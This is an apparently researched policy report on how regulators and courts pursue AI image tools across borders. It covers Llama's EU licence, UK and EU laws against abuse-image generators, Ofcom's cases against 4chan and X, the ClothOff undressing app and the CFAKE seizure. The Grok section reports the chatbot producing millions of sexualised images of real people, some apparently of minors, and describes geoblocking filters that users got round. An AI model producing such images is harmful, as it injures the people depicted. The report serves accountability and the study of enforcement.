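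A licence term cannot stop a file from circulating. Durner notes in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face's pages for Llama 3.2 refused downloads from the EU at Meta's request. But the licence lets users elsewhere copy and redistribute the weights, and a student in Ghent can download them from another person's account. The student would have no permission to use them, and Meta could sue if it identified the student, though courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects model weights. A bank or software company in Ghent would probably obey the restriction, because its customers and lawyers would ask which models it uses. The restriction therefore falls mainly on European businesses that follow the rules.

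### The British offence for models that make abuse images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, enacted the 2025 bill's proposal as an offence that applies to the model itself. For England and Wales, section 72 adds new sections to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, including section 46A, which makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the term covers a base model, a LoRA file and a website that runs either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and directors who consent to a company's offence are also liable.

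The offence depends on what a model or add-on was made or adapted for. An add-on trained on abuse images clearly falls within it. An ordinary image model that a user could misuse seems to fall outside it, although the word "facilitating" leaves prosecutors some room to argue otherwise. Accused people have a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the file was. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit organisations to hold such models for testing. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes a parallel offence for generators of intimate images.

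Section 46B has a separate exemption for hosts. A host that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was on arrival and removes it promptly on finding out. A site with a working complaints system can meet these conditions. The exemption can cover storing a user's model, but not building an abuse-image generator and answering customers' prompts with it, because no user provided the generator.

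The Act extends liability to acts committed abroad by British nationals and by companies formed under the law of any part of the UK. A British engineer who runs a hosting site from Texas could therefore commit the offence there. This extension does not cover an American company with American staff. Prosecutors might still argue that the company supplied a file in England when someone in Leeds downloaded it, but they would need to bring a defendant to court. The question is theoretical for now because Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law, and in July 2026 the government's legislation site still gave no starting date.

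### How far Ofcom can reach: 4chan

Civitai left before Ofcom fined it, so its case does not show what would have happened had it stayed and refused to comply. The best evidence on that comes from 4chan, an American discussion board with no connection to model hosting. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* puts 4chan's audience at over 20 million visitors a month.

Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) reports that the regulator asked 4chan in April 2025 for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and got no reply. In October it fined the company £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. On 19 March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, of which £450,000 was for failing to check the ages of users who could see pornography. It also set penalties totalling £800 a day, which could add about £48,000 by 1 June, when they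 end.

4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They argued that its demands violated their constitutional right to free speech and interfered with businesses that operate only in the United States. Ofcom replied that it was part of a foreign state and therefore immune. The forums invoked an exception for commercial activity, but Judge Rudolph Contreras held that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses do not do. He dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. He wrote that the plaintiffs were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

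Ofcom won the case, but the judge's remarks about collecting the fines favoured 4chan. He noted that the forums have no assets outside the US, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce a fine. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties in any case. The judge's remarks do not bind other courts, and he did not decide whether the fines were unconstitutional. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026) treats the remarks as nearly conclusive, but he is 4chan's lawyer.

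Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Online Safety Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked the UK and three were running as before.

By blocking British visitors, Civitai has arguably given Ofcom most of what it can demand. In July 2026 Ofcom (2026) closed its case on a foreign suicide forum, announcing that a block on British visitors was the fullest result the Act allowed and that it could not ask a court for anything more. If a site refuses to block British visitors, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment and advertising companies to withdraw their services, but only if the breach is continuing. An unpaid fine is not enough.

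The case for Ofcom's approach is that British sites would otherwise have an incentive to move abroad to escape their duties to British users. 4chan answers that it publishes from American computers under American law, and that Britain can block the site within the UK. Byrne accepts that the UK has a sovereign right to do this. The main disagreement is over who should do the blocking. A company with British staff and revenue, such as X, which Ofcom has also investigated, does not have 4chan's option of leaving the blocking to Britain.

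### American bills against foreign orders

The 4chan dispute led to a bill in Wyoming. Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* traces the idea to 4chan's lawyers, who objected that a foreign regulator could threaten American sites with large fines while being immune from lawsuits itself. The original bill, HB 70, would have stopped Wyoming's courts and officials from enforcing foreign censorship judgments and let targets sue foreign states for damages.

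The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 46 votes to 12 on 23 February 2026. Its sponsors later cut it down, and Byrne (2026), in *The Diet GRANITE Act*, says the cuts included a provision meant to make state officials take the ban on cooperation seriously. The bill does not seem to have become law. The bill tracker Legilist lists it as having failed on 3 March. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) is a working draft of a new version for the 2027 session.

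Federal law decides when a person can sue a foreign government in the United States, so a claim against Ofcom under a Wyoming statute would probably fail on immunity grounds, as 4chan's did. Supporters therefore turned to Congress, where Representative Michael Rulli of Ohio introduced a federal GRANITE Act on 27 August 2026. It would bar all American courts from enforcing a foreign judgment, fine, order or demand based on a foreign censorship law, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). The Swedish commentary *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026) adds that targets could ask a federal court to declare a demand unenforceable but could not claim damages or seize foreign assets.

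Supporters argue that the threat of a fine can make a company remove lawful speech even if nobody could collect the fine. Rep. Davidson's office, which is promoting a similar bill, cites 197 formal requests for information that Ofcom sent to businesses with American addresses. Byrne says only four of the sites refused, all of them his clients. If so, most of the companies answered rather than refused, though a request for information is not an order to delete anything. Inserra (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The GRANITE Act*, argues that the bill would protect Americans of every political view and provide targeted relief.

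The bill would help a small host like Civitai, which could ignore a British fine with greater confidence, more than it would help large companies. Alexandersson points out that most big social networks have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, from which EU regulators could still collect. The bill also would not stop a company from changing its rules worldwide to keep its European customers. It would not weaken a British court's blocking order or require a card processor to serve a site it dislikes. American prosecutors could still charge a host that knowingly distributed models for making abuse images.

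Congress had not passed either federal bill by late November 2026. Both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

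## ClothOff: an undressing app run from offshore

ClothOff is an undressing app, a service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Its operators have kept their names off the business since it appeared in 2023, whereas Civitai announced its departure from the UK and Meta published the licence terms that exclude European developers. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), a customer signs in with a Google, Apple, Discord or X account, uploads a picture and gets a few fakes free. Further pictures cost credits, and "VIP coins" buy extras such as putting the woman in a sexual pose. Sites of this kind run open-weight image models fine-tuned on pornography, so no model developer can cut them off.

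In September 2023 teenagers in Spain used ClothOff to make sexual images of 21 girls aged between 11 and 17, according to a lawsuit described by the radio station New Jersey 101.5. A Spanish juvenile court put fifteen schoolchildren on probation the following year. They lived in the same town as the girls and the police found them easily, but the app's operators were elsewhere.

### Who runs it

AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, is the best-documented part of ClothOff's structure. It is a defendant in the lawsuit that a teenager filed in New Jersey in October 2025, and Italy's data protection authority addressed an order to it that month. The territory's public register does not list shareholders, so outsiders can learn little from it about who is in charge.

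The New Jersey plaintiff also accuses a brother and sister from Minsk, Belarus, of developing and running ClothOff. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, traces this link to reporting by The Guardian. The brother denied any connection when the newspaper reached him in 2024. No court is known to have tested the allegation.

According to Bellingcat's 2024 investigation *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, ClothOff belonged to a loose network with three other undressing brands, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes. Each brand ran near-identical sites under many domain endings, such as .io and .vip, and the investigators found 35 similarly named domains on one dedicated server. Older versions of at least three ClothOff sites listed Itai Tech, a British company that otherwise appeared on Undress and Nudify sites. A blog had interviewed ClothOff's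 supposed chief executive by email, and his portrait appeared to be AI-generated.

Shared servers and page designs show that the brands had dealings with each other but do not prove common ownership. The New Jersey plaintiff alleges that several undressing sites use ClothOff's API, which lets other sites send pictures to ClothOff and get fakes back. If she is right, some of the lookalikes may be resellers.

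San Francisco's lawyers named a different owner, alleging in March 2025 that Clothoff.io and several similar web addresses belonged to Sol Ecom, a Florida corporation whose main office was an apartment in Los Angeles. They made the claim "on information and belief", meaning they thought it true but did not know it directly. They stated Sol Ecom's ownership of DrawNudes without that qualification. Both suits could be right if the Florida company held the domain names or collected the money while another company ran the service, or if the business changed hands. But a victim who wants to sue has to name a defendant, and two sets of lawyers with months to investigate named different ones.

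### San Francisco's suit

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024 under California's unfair competition law, which lets a city lawyer act against a business that breaks other laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that he faced "an uphill battle" because so many of the defendants were abroad. She added that if they ignored the suit, the city could win by default and obtain orders affecting the companies that register domain names.

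The amended complaint of March 2025 covered a trade spread across companies in Florida, New Mexico, England and Estonia, and individuals in Estonia, Spain, Illinois and China. Few of them had picked a classic offshore haven. Estonia and England both let foreigners set up companies cheaply online, and both have courts that cooperate with American ones.

Briver, the New Mexico company, settled first. It accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars (which sell domain names) and registries (which keep the master list for an ending such as .com) had also cooperated during the investigation, without waiting for a judgment. By June 2025 ten sites were offline "or no longer accessible in California", though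 a site that blocks Californians can still serve people in Nevada.

Progress then slowed. In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that his office had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected default judgments against three more, all of them British or Estonian companies. It was still trying to serve the man in China. Eleven sites had shut down, at least in California, up from ten eight months earlier. Chiu did not list Sol Ecom, the alleged owner of Clothoff.io, among the companies settling or heading for default.

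Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) expected wider free-speech challenges under the US First Amendment. An operator would have to appear in court to raise one, and hidden operators have avoided doing so.

ClothOff seems to have grown during the lawsuit. In 2025 a former employee told the German magazine Der Spiegel that the operators were unimpressed by the suit and had bought a network of rival services. The magazine found evidence that ClothOff owned at least ten of them, and the employee put its annual budget at about €3 million. A disgruntled former employee has reasons to exaggerate, but the purchases fit the overlapping brands Bellingcat had seen a year earlier. They would also make enforcement harder, because shutting down one brand would leave the owner with the others.

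### Italy's order and the New Jersey case

Italy's data protection authority acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies outside the Union that offer services to people in it. Making a fake nude from someone's photo counts as processing that person's personal data. At the start of October 2025 the authority provisionally ordered the British Virgin Islands company to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and announced a wider inquiry into undressing apps. Italy could issue the order without finding the operators, but this gave it no control over their money. The order also would not cover a customer in Belgrade who uploads a photo of a woman in Milan, because that customer is not an Italian user.

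The New Jersey plaintiff was 14 when a classmate allegedly used ClothOff on a beach photo from her Instagram account. She first sued the classmate. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that because the claims involve federal child pornography law, people in such cases invoke their constitutional right against self-incrimination, so it is very hard to learn what happened. She filed her second suit in federal court with help from a Yale Law School clinic, and it asks for the removal of the site and its images. According to India Weekly, it also names the messaging service Telegram as a nominal defendant because Telegram hosted bots that gave access to ClothOff. A nominal defendant is one that the plaintiff does not accuse of the main wrong but wants the court's order to bind.

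Before an American court can rule against a defendant, the plaintiff has to deliver the court papers in a way the law accepts. For defendants in Minsk, this normally means sending the papers through a government office in Belarus under the Hague Service Convention, which can take many months and requires a correct address. A judge can allow other methods, such as email, if the plaintiff shows they are likely to reach the defendant. Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the main obstacle, and the plaintiff's lawyers were still trying to serve them in January 2026. The case was pending when New Jersey 101.5 reported on it that year.

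If the plaintiff serves the papers and nobody answers, she can ask for a default judgment. No treaty obliges Belarusian courts to enforce one, so the judgment's value would lie in the United States. An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows about it and acts together with the defendant. It is open to argument whether a company acts together with the defendant by merely keeping a domain name registered, but many registrars would rather comply than test the question in court.

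ClothOff told Fox News that using it to create child abuse images was "technically impossible" and that it blocked attempts to generate images of minors or of people who had not consented. The claim about consent is hard to believe, since San Francisco's lawyers found that ClothOff did not check for it. There is slightly more support for the claim about child abuse images, because the same lawyers accused several other sites of producing images of children but described Clothoff.io as producing images of adults. ClothOff may have added a filter after 2023, but that would not help the girls in Spain and New Jersey.

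### Operators who left an address

Meta had an easier target in CrushAI, a group of undressing apps that advertised heavily on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK, which it held responsible, in Hong Kong, where the company is registered. Meta therefore didn't have to serve papers abroad or persuade a foreign court to enforce an American judgment. According to Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning*, Meta said that the company had placed more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules. It asked for an order to stop the ads and for $289,200 in damages.

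Bellingcat found two more companies with apparent links to the apps, one in Hong Kong and one in Wuhan. The two Hong Kong companies had the same two shareholders. Investigators identified one of them partly through the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires app stores to verify traders and show their contact details to European users. Changing "us" to "nl" in the URL of an App Store page revealed the developer's street address and phone number. The address belonged to a firm that provides offices for other companies, and investigators traced the people behind the company through Hong Kong's company register.

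The CrushAI sites were offline by June 2025. Somebody answering the app's support email said the team had disbanded months before the US passed the Take It Down Act, so neither that law nor Meta's suit clearly caused the closure. Payment records in a trademark application suggest that one of the apps, Crushmate, had taken at least $45,584 in subscriptions by August 2024. Meta claimed more than six times that. A claim that size could persuade a small company to close, but the owners of a company with HK$100 of share capital could also abandon it and register another. In November 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that researchers had found more than 400 disguised undressing apps and sites and traced them to Chinese developers and another Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology.

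Ofcom also had a registered company to pursue: Itai Tech, the company from the older ClothOff pages, which has its registered office in Norwich. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech £50,000 because its site Undress.cc had no age checks to stop children seeing pornography, and £5,000 for not answering a request for information. By then the site had blocked British visitors. Like a chatbot that answers one person at a time, an undressing site may fall outside the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, so Ofcom used the rule for companies that publish pornography. An undressing site with good age checks would have complied with that rule.

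The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since created an offence covering tools that generate intimate images, similar to the one for models that make abuse images, and the EU has banned undressing systems under the AI Act. Prosecutors could use the British offence against a company like Itai Tech, which an English court can summon, although they would still have to find the people behind the Norwich address. The offence is much less useful against ClothOff, because Belarus does not normally extradite its citizens and a prosecution would depend on one of the operators travelling. British customers are easier to prosecute, because requesting such a fake is a crime in England and Wales.

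### What an undressing site buys from other companies

An operator in hiding still needs customers to find the site, open it and pay. They usually arrive through an advertisement, a search or a link on Telegram. A registrar keeps the domain name working. A content delivery network, which stores copies of pages close to visitors, speeds up the site and hides the address of the real server. A hosting company may supply that server, and Google or another large company may handle the login. The operator can run the image model without anyone's permission, but it gets most of the rest from companies with offices, lawyers and reputations to protect.

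In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Santiago Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis (2025) reviewed 85 undressing sites by hand for Indicator and inspected their source code to see which companies supplied them. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites (73%), and 53 (62%) offered Google's sign-in. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Lakatos and Mantzarlis estimated that the trade was worth up to $36 million a year.

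The first count combines two services, content delivery and hosting. If Cloudflare withdraws content delivery, the site becomes slower and easier to trace but can stay online from its own server. If a host closes the account, the site goes down until the operator finds another host. Either loss can be brief, because the operator can copy the site's files to a new host within hours, and ClothOff's many domain endings gave it spare names to use.

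Payment is harder to replace. Most large payment companies ban this business, so ClothOff hid it from them. Bellingcat found that ClothOff's customers could "buy" video game keys on G2A, a games marketplace, and receive ClothOff credits in return. Salespeople called dealers, available on chat around the clock, sent buyers links to someone's personal PayPal account or to a shop disguised as a computer repair business. The options changed with the visitor's country. One of the G2A sellers was a Delaware company whose chief executive lived in Valencia. In response to Bellingcat's investigation, PayPal, Skinsback and Shopify closed accounts or pages that took payments for ClothOff, and G2A suspended the sellers. Stripe closed an account that a Nudify site used, and Patreon closed one that Undress used. Each closure removed one brand's payment route and probably lost it some customers, because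 fewer people will pay a stranger for a game key than enter a card number. The sites also steered customers towards cryptocurrency, which has less oversight.

App stores distribute apps, handle payments and give a form of approval. In July 2026 Chiu wrote to Apple and Google demanding that they remove thirteen undressing apps, eight of them from Apple's store, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify*. In October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported a test using four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Even with parental controls on, the accounts could reach 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them in sexual videos. The apps had earned $3.9 billion, but that total includes general photo and video editors that also undressed people on request,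 so it can't be compared with Indicator's $36 million.

Three days after the researchers asked it for comment, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate intimate images without consent and tightened its rule on hidden features. Apps that the two companies removed still worked on the test phones. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads, but installed copies keep contacting the developer's server until someone shuts down the server too.

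An undressing app that runs as a Telegram bot needs neither a domain name nor an app store. A bot is an account run by a program, and an operator who loses one can open another and send out the new link. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, based on two weeks of research in June 2026, describes how free credits and referral messages draw in new users. Telegram could remove such bots faster than anyone else, which helps explain why the New Jersey plaintiff wanted the court's order to bind Telegram.

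The law gives most of these suppliers little reason to look for undressing sites among their customers. Section 230 protects an American host from most civil claims over what a customer's site does, and the Take It Down Act's removal duty applies to platforms that carry users' posts. California goes further with a state law, in force since January 2026, under which a company that still supplies a deepfake pornography service 30 days after receiving evidence about it can be treated as knowingly helping. This is useful when the operator is out of reach, because only the suppliers need to be within California's jurisdiction. But the law relies on notices about known sites, and operators can open new ones faster than lawyers can document them.

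### CFAKE: an arrest in Nice

In June 2026 police in three countries closed a deepfake site in a single operation. CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com published hundreds of thousands of forged sexual images of actresses, journalists, royalty and first ladies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Visitors could browse by tags such as "rape" and "forced". Italy's postal and cybersecurity police alerted American investigators to the site, and the Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which helps states obtain electronic evidence for each other. Paris prosecutors and the French gendarmerie ran a parallel investigation, and on 10 June they arrested a suspect in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency.

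American agents seized the two domains under a federal warrant, after a judge found probable cause that the site was breaking the Take It Down Act. It was the first domain seizure under the Act. An American company, Verisign, keeps the master list of all .com names, so an American warrant can redirect a .com address for every visitor, even if the server is abroad.

The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* credits the treaty's provisions on preserving, producing and seizing electronic evidence. Preservation comes first because a host may delete its records within weeks, long before a formal request arrives. The treaty achieved more because the suspect lived in France, which is a party to it, has its own law against sexual deepfakes and was willing to open a case. The American prosecutors also did not have to bring anyone to New Jersey.

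ClothOff's alleged operators are in Belarus, which has not joined the convention. The Take It Down Act would also be harder to apply to ClothOff than to CFAKE, because it forbids publishing such images, as CFAKE did, while ClothOff makes a picture and gives it to one customer. American prosecutors would have a stronger case under the law on child abuse images if they could show that ClothOff knowingly made sexual pictures of identifiable girls. That could justify seizing domain names even if they could not arrest anyone.

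In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized the domain names of twelve sites selling sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. No one had been arrested or charged. The case began when a woman complained after finding images of herself, according to Lane's *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (2026). The office said it would watch for the sites' return under other names, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said the companies hosting the content looked like a good place to start.

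## Grok's sexualised images and blocking by country

Unlike ClothOff's operators, who stayed out of reach by hiding, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, operated openly. In the winter of 2025–26 its chatbot, Grok, made millions of sexualised pictures of real people on X, the social network xAI also owned. X has a subsidiary in Ireland, offices elsewhere in Europe and revenue that regulators can collect from. Regulators had to work out which pictures broke their country's law, and whether a law written for social networks also covered a chatbot.

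### How many pictures

X users could reply to somebody else's photo and ask Grok's account to undress the person in it, and the account would post the result publicly. X introduced an editing function for real photos on 29 December 2025, according to an Independent article republished by Newswav. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) puts Grok's output over the next nine days at 4.4 million images, about fourteen times the total for the previous nine.

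They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of the posts and another to judge which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days to 8 January and estimated that 65%, or just over three million, were sexualised. CCDH also counted men and children, which explains much of the gap. Its estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to Newswav.

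Two other counts are consistent with these. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

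The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, about 0.5%, and scaled this up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the count also depends on human or automated judgements of the age of each generated face. CCDH's "sexualised" category also includes people in underwear or swimwear. AFP notes, in a report on SpaceDaily, that the estimate of three million does not show how many of the people pictured had not consented.

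### Two governments block Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia on 11 January. They were the first countries to do so, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. Both relied on internet providers to cut off access. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* describes a block on the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a web address into the number of a server. The provider's directory doesn't return the right number for Grok, but customers can switch to another company's directory in their phone's settings or use a VPN, and many did.

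A government can use a DNS block against Grok's own website, but it cannot block Grok's account on X this way without blocking all of X. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after X had promised safeguards. The blocks were easy to get round, but they gave both governments bargaining power. India instead warned X on 2 January that it could lose its safe harbour.

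### How X decided where a user was

On the night of 8 January, X limited image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January its safety team announced further restrictions in a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. The Grok account would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also "geoblock" the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

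Geoblocking means that a service estimates where each user is and applies that country's rule. It can draw on several signals:

- The IP address, which identifies a connection on the internet. Commercial databases match ranges of addresses to countries. A VPN replaces the user's address with one of its own, which may be abroad.
- The phone's position, from satellites or nearby Wi-Fi networks. This is precise, but the user can refuse to share it.
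- The phone number and SIM card, which show a home country. A tourist keeps both.
- The payment card, billing address or app store account. These are harder to fake, but they show where somebody banks or registered, and a free user may have supplied none of them.

To identify a user's country, most services start with the IP address because it comes with every request and needs no permission. X did not say in its announcement which signals it used to locate users.

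The service looks up the country each request comes from and checks whether a rule applies there. If one does, a filter examines the prompt, the finished picture or both, and the service refuses the request if the filter finds a real person in too little clothing. The weights are the same in every country, so a user who appears to be somewhere without a rule gets the picture that a user in Leeds cannot get. Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) pointed out this weakness. Retraining the model so that it could not draw such pictures would change the result for everyone, but it would cost far more than a filter and might interfere with lawful uses.

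X's rule also depends on the location of the person requesting the image, not the person shown in it. Someone in a country without a ban could ask Grok for an image of a named British actress in her underwear, and users in Britain could see it unless X also hid the post from them.

### What the tests found

Journalists found gaps in the restrictions within a day. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 15 January that free users could still alter a picture by clicking on it and choosing the edit button, although X had said that only subscribers could. TechSpot reported that staff at The Verge still got revealing edits in the UK, where the block was supposed to apply. According to TechSpot, the earlier subscription limit had done little because it stopped free users only when they replied to Grok in public, and left the same editing function open on the desktop site and in X's phone app.

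AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced the geoblock late on 14 January, so the subscription limit or changes that X had not yet announced probably caused most of the fall. A week later, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

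The restrictions covered the Grok account and Grok inside X, but not the separate Grok app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. AI Forensics found that the app and website produced depictions of full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding images of people who seemed to be minors, which it reported to French regulators. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform.

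These tests provide evidence about X's filters and the products X left out, but only weak evidence about geoblocking as a technique, because none measured how often X misidentified a user's country.

### Australia's threshold for child images

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, received complaints about Grok images of adults and children. In January it said the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual exploitation material, so it issued no removal notices for them. It was still assessing the complaints about adults under a separate scheme for image-based abuse.

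This finding does not contradict CCDH's count, because the two used different definitions. A picture of a girl in a bikini can be sexualised by CCDH's criteria and still fall short of what Australian law treats as exploitation. The finding does, however, make some later descriptions of the scandal too confident. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material and calls this the kind of content whose illegality is least in doubt. That is right for explicit images, but whether a picture of a child in swimwear is illegal depends on the country. The English test of indecency is easier to meet than the EU's definition.

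The pictures of adults raise a similar problem. Until 6 February, English law punished sharing fake intimate images but not creating them. It can treat a picture of someone in underwear as intimate, but whether a picture of someone in a bikini counts is arguable. X's announcement put both in the same category, which was broader than the law in many places, so X did not have to draw the line country by country.

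### Ofcom and the standalone chatbot

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and on 12 January opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom is investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides the social network. The standalone Grok app and website belong to xAI.

That division mattered because the Act's duties on illegal content apply to what users share with each other and to what a search service finds. Ofcom explained on 3 February that these duties generally don't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. X has to deal with the picture if that person posts it there, but no duty to prevent it applies if the person keeps it, even though the person may have committed a crime. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must still check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said that it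 could not investigate the making of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

Under such a rule, the same model given the same photo creates a regulatory problem when it replies publicly but hardly any when it replies privately, even though AI Forensics had found the more explicit results in private use. The gap would be smaller if the website let users see one another's pictures, because Ofcom considers that the Act covers pictures users can share with others on the service.

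In February the government promised to close the gap by using the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to place all chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content. Ofcom cannot enforce the new duties until they take effect. The Information Commissioner's Office could already act under British data protection law, which it enforces and which also covers pictures that only the user sees. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into both X and xAI, and it is examining how they developed Grok as well as how they deployed it.

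Ofcom's case against X has moved slowly. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulatory decisions, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok for February and March, in which its researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October by setting aside the duties protecting children, without reaching a finding on them. Ofcom had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X in some circumstances, and X had fixed this. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

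Ofcom is still investigating compliance with the duties on illegal content, reporting and complaints. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, the step before any fine, and it promised another update by the end of the year. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok in less than two weeks, but Ofcom said in February that the bar for a court order blocking a service was high and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because of the effect on free expression.

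### The European Commission's case

On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of that law. Under the Act's strictest rules, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year and reduce them. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced these risks before it added Grok's functions.

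Vergnolle, a law scholar, read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images on X as low risk. She argues that X cannot excuse the omission by treating Grok as somebody else's product, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and the duty to assess risks covers both. Her argument is strong for the Grok account and for Grok inside X, but weaker for the separate app, which people can use without opening X.

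She treated the inquiry as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Unlike the sites that Ofcom and the Commission dealt with in the previous cases, X had a local office that criminal investigators could search. Paris prosecutors searched it on 3 February. Le Monde reported in March that they suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value.

### The EU's new bans

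The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the AI Act, adding two prohibited practices to Article 5. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

The first ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material as the 2011 directive defines it, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist.

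Read literally, those words could outlaw almost any capable image generator. A new paragraph 1a therefore limits when a provider breaks the rules. The provider is liable if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It is also liable if two further conditions both hold:

- The system's design, training or functions make the forbidden result "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
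- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that result, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

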